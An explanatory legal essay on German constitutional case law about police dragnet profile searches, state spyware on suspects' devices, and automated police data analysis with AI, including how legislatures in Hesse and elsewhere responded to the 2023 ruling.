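The search was over by the time the court ruled. By 10 December 2001 the police had deleted the 5.2 million records that did not match the profile, and the BKA had deleted the "sleepers" file in June 2003. The court reversed the two appeal decisions, sent the case back to Düsseldorf and ordered the state to pay the student's costs. It did not decide whether the search had also discriminated against him because of his religion, a question that may have mattered most to many of the men on the list.

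After the checks, the Düsseldorf police wrote to about 11,000 people to tell them about the data collection and when they planned to delete the data. By then, the recipients could only ask a court to declare that the search had been unlawful. The students in Hamburg could not undo their interviews either. In 1983 the court had suspended the census two weeks before it began, but in this case the police had filtered the data within three days of the first order.

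Quicker decisions in the lower courts could do more to stop the searches. By 2004, according to Achelpöhler and Niehaus, students had won appeals in Hesse, Berlin and North Rhine-Westphalia. A successful appeal ended the search for everyone in states where a judge had to order it. But where a police chief could order it, a ruling protected only the person who had sued, and the police could in theory continue the search with everyone else's data.

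The ruling mattered more for later searches. Since 2001, most state legislatures had weakened the conditions for profile searches, and more than half of the states no longer required a danger at all. The judges had reviewed only North Rhine-Westphalia's 1990 law, so the other statutes remained in force. But police who used one of them without a specific danger could now expect to lose in court.

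## Germany 2008 and 2025: state spyware

The search for sleepers used records that universities and registration offices already held. With spyware, the state can take information from a suspect's computer without the suspect noticing. The Federal Constitutional Court first reviewed such a power in its judgment of 27 February 2008, which created the IT-system right. It ruled on spyware again in two orders of 24 June 2025, by which time police were using it in criminal investigations.

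### The power to hack

A 2006 amendment allowed North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence service, which monitors groups it suspects of working against the constitution, to access computers secretly. Its officers could exploit a security flaw or install spyware, then read the disk, watch what the user was doing or control the computer remotely. It was the first German statute to expressly allow this. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that federal authorities had already searched a few computers this way without a specific law. They suspended these searches when the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, found no basis for them in the code of criminal procedure.

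The heads of the BKA and the federal domestic intelligence service told the judges that terrorists used computers to make contacts around the world and prepare attacks. If suspects encrypt their files and calls, officers who seize the computer or tap the line may get nothing readable. Spyware reads the data while the suspect has it open and, unlike a house search, gives no warning. But the two officials were not allowed to testify about earlier searches, so the judges could not learn whether any had succeeded. Technical experts said that a careful user could block at least some methods of access.

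The complainants included a journalist who visited extremist websites for her work, a member of the left-wing party Die Linke, and a lawyer whose clients included a leading member of the PKK, a Kurdish organisation. The intelligence service was watching both the party and the PKK. The journalist and the party member also used their computers for private purposes, so an officer searching them for political contacts would also have found a lot of private material.

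### Where the older rights stopped

The judges found that three older rights only partly covered this kind of intrusion. Telecommunications privacy protects messages because they travel through networks that neither the sender nor the recipient controls, so it no longer applies once a message has arrived. The inviolability of the home stops officers from observing what happens inside a house, even with equipment placed outside, but officers can enter a laptop anywhere over the internet, often without knowing or caring where it is. The judges regarded informational self-determination as protection against separate acts of data collection, whereas one intrusion can give access to a whole computer.

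According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the IT-system right that fills this gap applies to systems that can hold enough varied personal data for access to reveal essential parts of someone's life. It also covers methods that need no spy program, such as attaching a keystroke recorder or measuring the radiation from a screen. Users are protected even if their computer is easy to hack, but they must regard the system as their own and be able to expect that they control it, alone or with other authorised users.

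### The conditions for using spyware

For preventive use, the judges required factual indications of a specific danger to an "exceptionally significant" interest. This means above all someone's life, limb or liberty, but also public interests on which the existence of the state or of human life depends, such as vital infrastructure. The authorities may act somewhat earlier if there is an identifiable danger. The North Rhine-Westphalian law required only signs that the method would produce information about anti-constitutional activities. The government could not justify this lower threshold by arguing that an intelligence service has fewer powers than the police, because the intrusion harms the target equally whichever agency carries it out.

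A judge must normally approve the intrusion in advance, because people cannot challenge a search they do not know about. The legislature may choose another body if it is just as independent, and in urgent cases the review can come afterwards. Even on the government's generous reading, its own law required only an order from a ministry.

The core of private life is harder to protect, because spyware usually copies data automatically, before anyone knows which files are intimate. The judges therefore required two stages of protection. First, the law must require officers to avoid collecting intimate material as far as technology and the investigation allow. Second, someone must check what the software has collected and immediately delete any intimate material without using it. These rules limit the harm, but an official may still have to read part of a diary to find out that it is protected.

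The law had no such safeguards and was also unclear. It applied stricter conditions to intrusions comparable in "nature and severity" to intercepting communications, but gave no criteria for comparing them. The court declared the power void. The intelligence service could still read open websites and discussion forums, which normally does not interfere with any basic right.

### The argument over a new right

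The law professor Gerrit Manssen thought the new right was unnecessary, while Hoffmann-Riem, one of the eight judges who decided the case, defended it. The argument against it is that if informational self-determination protects a single address, it should also protect a hard disk full of letters. A court can demand stricter conditions for searching the disk because that intrusion is worse, so the judges could have reached the same three conditions without a new right.

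The court (BVerfG) later accepted part of this criticism in its second order of 2025, *Teilweise Verfassungswidrigkeit der strafprozessualen Ermächtigungen zur Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung und zur Online-Durchsuchung* (2025). Citing 2008 work by the legal scholars Gabriele Britz and Gerrit Hornung, it held that informational self-determination also protects people against access to large collections of data. It abandoned any different view it might have taken in 2008, reasoning that people might otherwise have no specific protection when the state obtained a large collection from somewhere other than their own computer.

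They kept the IT-system right for a different reason: it takes effect earlier. Suppose officers install spyware on a woman's phone and remove it a week later without copying anything. They have collected no data about her, so a right concerning the collection and use of data would hardly apply. But for a week they could have read or altered everything on the phone, and the flaw they used may have let in criminals as well. Under the IT-system right, the break-in itself is an interference. When officers do collect data by hacking someone's own device, the court now applies this right in place of informational self-determination.

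This justification is better than the one from 2008 because it does not depend on an artificially narrow reading of the older right. It also means that Manssen's side was largely correct about the data, while Hoffmann-Riem's side was largely correct about the machine.

### Spyware in criminal investigations

The 2008 judgment left legislatures free to write stricter laws, and they did. The law governing the BKA, like many police laws, now allows spyware, and GFF objects that the BKA may exploit security flaws to install it on suspects' computers. In August 2017 the federal parliament also added spyware to the code of criminal procedure, where its purpose is to solve crimes rather than prevent them. It created three powers:

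- **Source interception** lets police read communications on the device itself, before the sender's software encrypts them or after the recipient's software decrypts them.
- **Access to stored messages** covers communications still on the device, but only those dating from after the judge's order. It makes up for the days or weeks that police may need to get the software working.
- **An online search** opens the entire device, including everything stored on it and everything the user does.

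Several lawyers and privacy activists complained to the court in August 2018. The domestic intelligence service had kept one of them, who was also a journalist, under observation from 1970 to 2008. The court decided the case almost seven years after they complained, in the order known as *Trojaner II*. A separate complaint, about source interception under North Rhine-Westphalia's police law, failed in *Trojaner I*, issued the same day.

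Supporters of the powers argued that source interception merely restored what the police had before encryption, and so should need no stronger justification than a phone tap. A judge's order once let officers listen to a conversation they could understand, but the same order now usually gets them unreadable data. The federal prosecutor general called source interception one of the few methods that still work against organised crime.

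The 2008 judgment gave this argument some support. The court had said that only telecommunications privacy applied if technical and legal safeguards strictly confined the software to ongoing communications. In 2025 the court applied the IT-system right as well, because officers have to break into the device even to intercept only ongoing communications and, once inside, can endanger everything on it.

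They also found that "ongoing communications" had come to include far more than conversations. Source interception captures all internet traffic in readable form, including searches, online banking and data from fitness trackers. If the phone backs up to the cloud during surveillance, potentially everything stored on it is transmitted and so counts as communication. A study cited by the federal government found that 62 per cent of private internet users stored data in the cloud. The government of Saarland put the figure above 90 per cent, because phones come with cloud storage set up and some owners do not realise they are using it.

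The judges accepted that effective prosecution is a constitutional interest and that no milder method would work as well. But they now rated source interception as a very serious interference, departing from their assessment in an earlier ruling on the BKA's powers. Their answer to the phone-tap argument is convincing, because tapping a call in 1990 did not also give the police copies of every photograph in the caller's house.

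| Power | Rights the court applied to a person's own device | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source interception | IT-system right and telecommunications privacy | Void for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less |
| Access to stored messages | IT-system right | Void for the same offences |
| Online search | IT-system right and telecommunications privacy | Unconstitutional because of a formal mistake, but in force until parliament replaces it |

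### Which crimes are serious enough

Police may use source interception and access to stored messages only to investigate "particularly serious" offences, because the interference is so serious. The court judged an offence's seriousness mainly by its maximum prison sentence. An offence with a maximum above five years qualifies. One with a maximum of five years may qualify, depending on the interest the law protects, how the offence is committed and its consequences. An offence with a maximum of three years or less never qualifies. Police also need facts that point to a serious offence in the individual case, since a particular act can be minor even if the offence carries a long maximum sentence.

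The court struck down the use of spyware to investigate offences under about fifteen provisions, including those on distributing propaganda for banned organisations, supporting a criminal organisation, taking photographs that endanger military security and negligently causing a flood. Police can still tap the lines of people suspected of these offences in the ordinary way, because nobody challenged that power in this case. The heise online news report *Constitutional Court* describes the ruling as a ban on spyware against "everyday crime", which is misleading because simple theft and simple assault were never on the list of offences for which police could use it.

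The ruling may therefore change little in practice. Werdermann, a lawyer at GFF, says in heise online's *State Trojan ruling* that it is not yet clear whether police will have to use spyware less. He explains that suspected drug offences were the main reason for source interception, but that the public does not know exactly which offences the police relied on. The court did not decide whether the listed offences with a maximum sentence of five years are serious enough, because the complainants had not discussed them one by one.

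The conditions are weaker for people who only exchange messages with a suspect. Officers have not hacked these people's devices, so the IT-system right does not protect them. Telecommunications privacy still protects their live messages, and informational self-determination protects their stored ones, but the court required only that police be investigating a "serious" offence. The lower threshold suggests that the newer right makes a practical difference, although the court also considered how much less the police learn about these people.

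### What the court left in place

Although the online search is the most intrusive of the three powers, the court found it proportionate to allow it for offences with a maximum sentence above five years, as parliament had done. The court objected only to a formal mistake. The Basic Law requires a statute that restricts certain basic rights to name the article concerned, so that legislators know what they are restricting and debate it openly. Parliament had not named Article 10, which protects telecommunications privacy, for online searches. The court set no deadline for a new law, and parliament can correct the mistake without changing what the police may do.

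The complainants also wanted a rule requiring officers to break off an online search when it reaches the core of private life, as they must when listening in on a home. The judges refused. They reasoned that many programs run on a computer at once and much of the collection is automatic, so officers often cannot tell in time which data are intimate or stop only that part of the search. The deletion rules would have to deal with any intimate data collected as a result. This reasoning is realistic about the technology, but it gives people less protection when data are collected from the device that may hold most of their private life.

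The court gave people even less protection against security flaws. Police who want to use an unknown flaw have a reason not to report it to the manufacturer, and an unreported flaw leaves everyone else with the same software exposed to criminals. The judges took this danger into account when they assessed how serious the interference was. But they did not examine whether the state had failed in its duty to protect people's devices, because the complainants had not addressed existing IT security laws. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had asked for the spyware's source code to be examined, because judges who approve its use usually lack the technical knowledge to check what it does. The court found no adequate argument that the constitution required such an independent check in addition to a judge's order.

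### How often police use it

The federal government told the court that in 2022 judges across Germany ordered source interception or access to stored messages in 94 cases, and that police carried it out in 49. These figures exclude online searches and preventive use under police laws. Lower Saxony reported no criminal investigations involving source interception in 2023 and one in 2024.

The main reason for the small numbers may be technical. Police have to adapt the software to each target device's hardware and programs, and Schleswig-Holstein reported that a request for the BKA's help usually needs several weeks of preparation. State governments also said that police mostly keep the method for grave crimes or very secretive suspects. The figures therefore do not show that constitutional limits keep spyware rare. If breaking into each new phone could be automated, this technical obstacle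 would shrink and the legal conditions would matter much more.

The powers can still matter for security even if they are rarely used, since 49 investigations could involve some very dangerous people. Baden-Württemberg called source interception indispensable. However, the court received figures on orders and operations, not on convictions or prevented crimes, so it is not possible to tell from them how much the method achieves.

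### AI assistants

In 2008 the judges wrote that the IT-system right also covers "electronic assistants" that have many functions and can store various kinds of personal data. They probably meant pocket organisers, but the reasoning also fits a personal AI assistant that reads its user's messages, tracks their plans and logs in to their accounts. Such an assistant may well reveal more than a 2008 laptop, because it brings together information that used to sit in separate programs.

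If police hack a phone to reach the AI assistant on it, the right almost certainly applies, because the Federal Constitutional Court's 2025 order extends protection to data accessible from a device as well as data stored on it. The protection of integrity would also matter more than before, because an intruder who controls an assistant might send messages or move money in the user's name, in addition to reading and forging files as on an ordinary laptop.

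The legal position is less certain if the assistant runs on a company's servers and police ask the company for data. Users may think of the assistant as theirs, but the company can change it and can often read what it stores. The data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein told the court that police may not need spyware if a cloud provider cooperates, and called for new limits on such access. The federal prosecutor general confirmed that cloud and software companies can usually hand over readable data, although many are based abroad.

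A user could argue that a private account is a system under the user's own control, and a court might agree. If it did not, the user could still rely on the right to informational self-determination, which since 2025 clearly covers large collections of data wherever they are stored. But the conditions for access under that right might be weaker, so police could get the same diary more easily from the company than from the phone.

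Police who hacked a suspect's AI assistant might also try to question it, for example by asking for a list of everyone the suspect had argued with that year. Existing scholarship bears on whether the law would allow this. The legal scholars Tobias Singelnstein and Benjamin Derin argued in 2017 that the power to search a computer online does not let police switch on its camera or microphone to make new recordings, and Christian Rückert, who has written on digital evidence, agrees. The judges pointed out that the statute allows officers only to collect data from the system, which suggests that they may not use it to produce more. The scholars were writing about cameras and microphones, but their argument would also count against asking an assistant to write a new report on its user.

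The police could still copy the suspect's messages and give them to an AI system of their own. The German Journalists' Association warned the court that generative AI can build extremely intimate profiles from such material. The judges considered the interference so serious partly because today's methods of analysis are far-reaching, though their assessment did not mention generative AI. Two years earlier, in the case on Hesse and Hamburg, they had considered what police software may do with data the state already holds, and had also set special limits on the use of spyware data.

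## Germany 2023: police data analysis with AI

Software can infer new information about people from the many records police already hold. On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that laws in Hesse and Hamburg on using such software to prevent crime violated the right to informational self-determination, because they let police search almost any data by almost any method without an identifiable danger. The court still permitted automated data analysis, even with AI, under conditions that depend on how severely a particular system interferes with this right, and it explained how to judge that severity.

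### The platform in Hesse

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American software company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state parliament passed a law for the platform only in 2018, so the police were once again using a technique before a statute specifically allowed it. The government argued that officers missed signs of danger because police databases had developed separately, each with its own users and restrictions. It cited the murders that the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, committed around the country when police systems shared information poorly.

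The platform automatically copied data from three police databases at regular intervals. POLAS held data from criminal investigations, CRIME-ST held information for future investigations, and officers recorded all their cases in ComVor. The platform also drew on internal police messages, the contents of seized phones, and telephone traffic data, which show who contacted whom and when. Some of the traffic data came from radio cell queries, which collect the records of every phone that used a particular mast. One such query yields about 100,000 pieces of data, according to the federal data protection commissioner, and data from two years of queries were accessible in Hesse.

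The platform had no direct connection to the internet and did not use data from the domestic intelligence services. Officers could add files from other states or from abroad in individual cases, and data from social networks if a court had ordered it. The 2,099 people with access, most of them detectives, had special training and different levels of access. In about 12,000 of the roughly 14,000 cases a year, officers used the platform as a precaution against serious offences that might happen later. In the rest, they used it to avert a danger. The court's ruling concerned the precautionary power.

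ComVor was the most troubling data source because it contained crime reports, notes on traffic accidents and the names of witnesses. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since anyone the police had documented was involved in something. On that view, a witness to a car crash who gave an officer her phone number belongs in the data that software searches for future offenders.

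Hamburg copied most of Hesse's law in 2019 but had not used it. Its legislators replaced the term "data analysis" with "data interpretation", partly to signal that they did not want self-learning systems. The judges saw no significant difference between the two terms, and the rest of the provision still allowed data mining. GFF and other organisations had challenged the Hesse law in 2019. The German Journalists' Union joined them in the Hamburg complaint of November 2020, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

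### Why analysis is a separate interference

Hesse's government stressed that the platform used only data the police had obtained lawfully. If officers may keep a record, it is not obvious why they should need further justification to have a computer read it.

The judges agreed that officers have always followed up old information and compared it with other sources. But software can process far more than any officer could read, and by linking records it can produce information that none of them contains. For example, a man might have reported a bicycle stolen outside an addiction clinic, later witnessed a fight in the same street, and been listed in the contacts of a drug dealer's seized phone. No officer would have a reason to look at those three records together, but a program that links them might mark him as a probable drug user, although he could be a nurse at the clinic.

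The Federal Constitutional Court held that automated data analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, including people it never flags. In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), an order on a database shared by the police and intelligence services, the court had already found that data mining makes the interference more serious. Since 2023 the state has had to justify both the new use of data it collected for another purpose and the new knowledge the analysis can generate.

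Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that merging police files into a permanent pool is already a serious interference before anyone runs an analysis, because the pool includes victims, witnesses and bystanders. In the 2023 judgment, the court treated the linking of separate data as part of the interference, but measured severity mainly by what the software could then reveal. Botta has a good point about permanent pools, because everyone in one is exposed to every later search. A platform that assembled files afresh for each case and then deleted the copy would avoid most of this problem.

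### Hypothetical recollection and its limits

The rule on new uses of previously collected data comes from a 2016 judgment on the BKA's counter-terrorism powers. Judges previously asked whether a new use was "incompatible" with the original purpose, which gave legislators little guidance. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) replaced this test with hypothetical recollection, under which judges ask whether the constitution would let the state collect the data again for the new purpose.

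Officers might lawfully tap the phone of a man they suspect of planning a bomb attack and hear him say that his cousin sells stolen bicycles and that a friend called Jonas wants to buy a gun to settle a quarrel. The constitution would not allow something as intrusive as a phone tap just to protect bicycles, so the officers may not pass the remark about the cousin to colleagues who deal with theft. It would allow a phone tap to protect a life, so the remark about Jonas passes this part of the test.

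The colleagues must also have a specific basis for further investigation, and the friend's name and his reason for wanting a gun provide one. They do not have to show an identifiable danger again, though they would have to if they wanted to tap Jonas's phone. The test is therefore easier to meet than its name suggests, because the new purpose must be as important as the old one but the facts can be weaker. Under the stricter rule for spyware and bugged homes, one remark about a gun might not be enough.

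Justice Eichberger dissented in 2016, arguing that the constitution did not support such detailed and rigid instructions to parliament and that legislators should have more freedom to judge how dangers might develop. The majority replied to the dissenters that purpose limitation would mean almost nothing in security law if data could be reused for purposes that were not comparably important. The majority had the better argument on this point. Without that limit, a wiretap approved to stop a bombing could supply evidence for any minor case, and officers would have a reason to seek wiretaps with that use in mind.

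In terrorism cases, the 2016 judgment also allowed police to start covert surveillance without knowing what kind of attack might occur or when, if a person's own conduct makes it specifically probable that they will commit one in the near future. The judges gave the example of someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp. Merely fitting a profile, as the student in the 2006 case did, is not enough. Parliament later rewrote the BKA's law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024) found parts of the new version unconstitutional as well.

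Hypothetical re-collection works only if officers know where each piece of data came from. At the hearing in the Hesse and Hamburg case, everyone agreed that the police were not labelling their data by origin and could not do so in the case management system. Hamburg's lawyer suggested that its law was entirely exempt from purpose limitation. The judges did not find this reading unreasonable, given how hard it is to apply purpose limitation to each record with software meant to merge them.

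Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because the rule tests each record separately and is based on the assumption that a person will compare a manageable number of them. In the example of the man near the clinic, the police might be entitled to use each of the three records, and the rule would then not stop them from combining all three. The harm comes from the combination, so the judges added a test of the analysis itself.

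### The severity scale

The first step of the new test is to determine how deeply the analysis can intrude. *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis* (Brodowski, 2024) groups the factors by the data, the processing and the resulting information.

**Type and amount of data.** The analysis intrudes more on people's rights when the software can use more data, or more revealing data. Parliament can reduce the intrusion by excluding social networks, biometric data, files from other authorities, or anything that officers obtained through especially intrusive surveillance. It can also restrict the data to suspects and their close contacts, set deletion dates, or make officers add files by hand for each case. The judges also considered the burden lighter for people who do not match if the software rules them out within seconds and the police take no further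 action.

**Open or targeted search.** The mildest method is a cross-check, in which an officer enters someone's details and the software finds matching records. Each linking step the software then takes without human input can make the interference more serious. The interference is much more serious if the search is open, meaning that the software looks for statistical peculiarities instead of starting from the facts of a case. The police then get from the search the suspicion they would normally need to justify it. The judges held that police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds in the individual case or rules limit the methods.

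**Machine evaluation of people.** Software that only identifies dangerous places, such as a junction with many robberies, is generally less intrusive than software that produces information about particular people. The interference is especially serious if the software goes beyond finding matches and assesses how dangerous someone is, which the judges called "predictive policing". Strict rules on how officers may use the results can make the interference less serious.

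**Error and discrimination.** False results can lead the police to innocent people, so the software's error rate matters, as does whether anyone can find and correct the errors. The judges accepted that automation might prevent some discrimination but warned that it could also make discrimination worse. Under the Basic Law, the risk becomes less acceptable the more the results can disadvantage people on prohibited grounds, such as origin or religion.

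If nobody can follow how the software linked one record to another, the person affected cannot challenge the result and a data protection officer cannot check it. Even a program with fixed rules can be impossible to follow if it has enough of them.

### What the court said about AI

According to *Artificial intelligence in court*, a commentary from the Bavarian research institute bidt, Hesse was using only an ordinary algorithm. AI came into the case because neither law excluded it. The two states argued that the technology of the time did not allow unlimited analysis, but the judges refused to consider this. They assessed everything the laws permitted, including what later technology might make possible.

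This may be the most important part of the judgment for future AI, because a supplier can add a powerful function in a software update without a vote in parliament. A parliament can easily use the statute to rule out uses it does not want, whereas people who do not know that the police have analysed their data cannot object when the software changes. This is a reply to critics who might object that the court struck down laws over uses that nobody had planned.

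The judges used "self-learning systems" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably. They thought the benefits and dangers of such systems both come from their ability to refine search profiles or create new ones. A self-learning system can use its new profiles in the next stage of the analysis and produce its own assessments of people. As it learns, it may move so far from what its programmers wrote that the state can no longer supervise it. The judges supported this concern by citing the EU court's 2022 ruling on airline passenger data. They added that if the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might manipulate or read the data unnoticed.

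Police may therefore use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards that make up for the loss of scrutiny. The judges described these safeguards only in part. If software looks for statistical correlations in large amounts of data, the data must be good enough and their selection must not distort the results or discriminate. Complex matching programs need safeguards against their high error rates, and parliament may have to provide for official monitoring of their performance over time. For any analysis meant to prevent crime, officers must write down why they included particular datasets, so that someone can check their reasons later.

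These rules should also cover a model that stops learning before the police receive it, although the wording leaves room for a supplier to argue otherwise. In many AI models, training sets internal values that then stay the same during use. The judges did contrast self-learning systems with programs that cannot develop independently, but they described the latter as rigidly programmed, and nobody programs the rules of a trained model by hand. Their main worry was that people cannot check how the system reached a result, which applies equally to a model that has finished learning.

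### From severity to threshold

The judges then matched the conditions for using a system to its severity.

| Severity of the analysis | Conditions for using it |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example because it can produce personality profiles | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb or liberty |
| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold to protect a particularly weighty interest |
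| No deeper insight than officers could realistically gain by slower manual work, or results about places only | Purpose limitation may be enough |

Police need some grounds for even the mildest kind of analysis. The law must also provide for transparency, legal protection and oversight, which can take the form of random checks.

If a parliament wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the statute itself must set the main limits. It must specify which datasets the platform may include, restrict the degree of automation, and expressly exclude self-learning systems. Police authorities may settle the technical details if they document and publish them. Publication makes up for the lack of court challenges to secret analysis, since such challenges would otherwise clarify a vague power over time.

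Under this judgment, police may use self-learning systems to analyse personal data only when there is an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. bidt's commentary calls this a "yes, but" to AI and argues that the reasoning extends to other state authorities. That extension is plausible for the severity scale, because the right to informational self-determination binds all state authorities. The thresholds would be harder to apply elsewhere, since a tax office or a school authority does not normally deal with dangers to life.

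### Grading two designs

Two imaginary systems at opposite ends of the scale show how the test works. In the first, a detective investigating a series of armed robberies looks up a suspect's name in a single database of people suspected of serious offences, and the software lists the matching records. In the second, a self-learning system goes through all police files every night and scores two million people on how likely they are to commit a violent crime.

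| Factor | Name search | Scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One file, limited to suspects | All files, including those on witnesses and victims |
| Starting point | A named suspect in a particular case | No case and no suspect |
| Result | Records that match the name | An assessment of how dangerous each person is |
| Error | Mostly people with the same name | Wrong scores that look like correct ones |
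| Discrimination | Limited, though the file may reflect biased policing | High, because the system can learn from biased records |
| Scrutiny | The detective can read each record | Possibly nobody can explain a score |
| Severity | Little or none beyond the original collection | Very serious |

The detective could have found everything the name search turns up by going through the file herself, though more slowly. Purpose limitation is probably enough, and the robberies give her a reason to search.

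The police would need an identifiable danger to life or a similar interest before using the scoring system, but the system runs every night to find out whether such a danger exists. No wording of the threshold could make this use constitutional, because the police would have to know beforehand what they are using the system to find out. Its errors would also affect many people. If the system wrongly gave one person in a thousand a high score, the police would have about 2,000 innocent people to look into.

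The court's reasoning leaves some room for a narrower use of AI. Suppose police know that members of a particular group are preparing to attack a synagogue within weeks. They could perhaps use a learning system to search suitable files for the group's other members, if a statute allowed it and provided the special safeguards. The same software would then serve a purpose that existed before the search.

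Designs between these extremes are harder to assess. A program might link three databases in two fixed steps, start from a known suspect and list his contacts without scoring them. It has no self-learning component, but it reveals relationships, which the judges counted as a sign of severity. They listed many factors without weighting them, so competent lawyers could disagree about whether police need an identifiable danger before using the program. Brodowski criticises the test for its complexity and ambiguity. The criticism is fair, although a fixed formula would probably have become outdated as the software changed. The safest course for legislators is to choose limits that leave little doubt about what the test requires.

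In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) regard the choice of datasets as an especially useful way for parliament to control how severely the analysis interferes with rights. In the uncertain example, removing witnesses and victims from the three databases would make the interference much less severe, and would be easier to verify than a promise about how an algorithm behaves.

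### Why both laws failed

The laws in Hesse and Hamburg put almost no limits on the data or methods police could use. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), police could create comprehensive profiles of people and groups "with just one click". Laws this broad needed to set the strictest threshold for using the analysis, but the two states required only a "justified individual case" and the aim of preventing serious offences.

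Hesse defended its law by saying that police practice was narrower than the statute allowed. It said the police ran an analysis only if they suspected that someone had already committed a listed offence and expected similar offences to follow. That expectation would make sense for a burglar who has broken into six flats in the same way. But it emerged at the hearing that the police always assumed more offences would follow for some types of crime, and that they treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every case. None of this practice was in the statute, so the police could have changed it at any time.

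The list of offences was also a problem because it included acts of preparation. If police may act on the risk of a preparatory offence, they can intervene long before anyone is in danger. The judges accepted such lists only if the statute also requires a danger to the interest that the offence protects, such as human life.

The court had upheld a comparable federal power in 2020. The power allows data mining in the counter-terrorism database for specific projects to prevent certain terrorist offences, where facts suggest that someone will commit one. The judges read it as requiring an identifiable danger. That decision supports the court's claim that the constitution allows data mining under a sufficiently narrow law.

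The court agreed that police face growing amounts of data in very different formats, and that automated analysis can reveal signs of serious crime that manual searches would miss. It also suggested that Hesse could build on its existing practice in a law with tighter limits on data and methods. The police relied heavily on the platform, judging by the number of cases, but that number doesn't measure how many crimes they prevented with it.

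Hamburg lost its precautionary power at once. Hesse temporarily kept its own, but the court required suspicion and written reasons, and barred officers from including anything from bugged homes, hacked computers, phone taps, telecommunications traffic data, long-term observation, undercover officers or informants. The expected offences had to threaten life, limb or the security of the state. These rules did not require an identifiable danger, so for a few months Hesse's police worked under a lower threshold than the constitution demanded for a law as broad as theirs.

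### What the court did not decide

The power to analyse data to avert a danger stayed in force in both states. Police in Hesse used it in about 2,000 cases a year. The court did not approve this power, because it considered only the threshold for using the precautionary power and rejected the other complaints as insufficiently argued. It therefore also did not examine whether the laws protected sufficiently important interests, or whether the police complied with purpose limitation, even though the hearing had shown that the police were not labelling their data.

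The judges also left open whether a law that already requires an identifiable danger must limit the data and methods police use. If that requirement is enough, police could run any software on all their files once someone's life is in danger, subject to the special safeguards for self-learning systems. Otherwise, parliament would have to decide which kinds of AI the police may use even in those cases.

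The court has also not decided whether any particular set of safeguards is enough for self-learning systems. The Chaos Computer Club, whose representative Constanze Kurz spoke at the 2022 hearing, argued in a 2026 statement on Hesse's law that today's language models cannot meet the requirements. It cited their error rates and the difficulty of reproducing and tracing their results.

These are serious objections to letting a language model decide who is dangerous. They are weaker against a model that finds passages in a long case file and shows the officer where each one is, because she can check them. The 2023 judgment set no maximum error rate and did not require a system to always give the same answer, so a complete ban on language models would go further than the court did. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, notes that police analysis tools already regularly count as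 high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, but that many constitutional limits remain unsettled. The court may soon have to settle some of them, because complaints against two of the newer laws are pending (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*).

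## How German legislatures responded to the 2023 judgment

Hesse and Hamburg rewrote their laws after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them, and other parliaments began writing their own. Bäuerle describes a wave of legislation at the federal and state levels. Saxony-Anhalt and Baden-Württemberg drafted powers for automated data analysis in 2025, and federal bills followed in 2026.

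The Federal Constitutional Court had let legislators choose between setting a high threshold for using the software and tightly limiting its data and methods. Bergemann and Kinz find it hard to understand why legislators have so rarely adopted the measures the court described for making the analysis less intrusive.

### Hesse's new section 25a

Hesse amended its police law in 2023, as the court had required. The new section 25a lists the data the platform may include: case records, investigation files, police information systems, telecommunications and traffic data, the contents of seized devices, and messages between police forces. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, point out that the law excludes data based on how police obtained it in only two cases: recordings from bugged homes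 and material from online searches of a whole device. They wrote to the court for the Chaos Computer Club, which also supports a complaint against Bavaria's law.

The permanent law admits more data than the court's temporary rules did in 2023, including data from phone taps and traffic data. A law with a higher threshold may admit more data, so this difference alone does not make the permanent law unconstitutional.

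The platform can now receive information about psychiatric patients too. Under Hesse's amended mental health law, clinics must warn the police before discharging someone held as a danger to others if there are signs that the person might still be a danger. They must also pass on any information the police need to assess the risk.

Section 25a contains two general principles rather than firm limits on data and methods. The larger the group of officers with access, the less data they can use, and an analysis may be more complex if the reason for it is more serious. The second principle resembles the court's scale of severity, but an officer cannot determine from it whether a particular program is too complex to use for a series of burglaries. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* objects that the legislature left essential rules to the police. The objection is sound if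 police may act before there is an identifiable danger, because the court then lets them decide only technical details.

On 13 December 2024 Hesse also lifted restrictions on AI. According to the official reasons for the change, AI should extend what hessenDATA can do. Kurz and colleagues write that police may now use systems that process large amounts of unstructured data, learn from them and create new links. This is the riskiest part of the law because section 25a also covers preventive work against serious offences. If police may use AI for that work before there is an identifiable danger, the amendment contradicts the 2023 judgment.

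The law requires the software to produce reliable findings and the police to ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use. But Kurz and colleagues found no binding procedure for checking that an update keeps to these rules. The head of the authority can order "significant changes" to the system after hearing from the state's data protection commissioner, but it is unclear who decides whether an update is significant. The police must log who opens the platform, but not what the software does with the data.

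Outside experts can inspect such software, but the results soon go out of date. In 2023 the research institute Fraunhofer SIT examined Bavaria's version for 430,000 euros. The institute could not estimate the error rate or track later changes, and the version now in use probably differs a good deal from the one it tested.

### Fifteen thousand uses a year

Before the judgment, Hesse's police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. Reporters for the public broadcasters NDR and WDR, cited by Kurz and colleagues, put the figure in 2025 at 15,000 uses a year, or about 60 each working day. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they are no evidence that police use has fallen.

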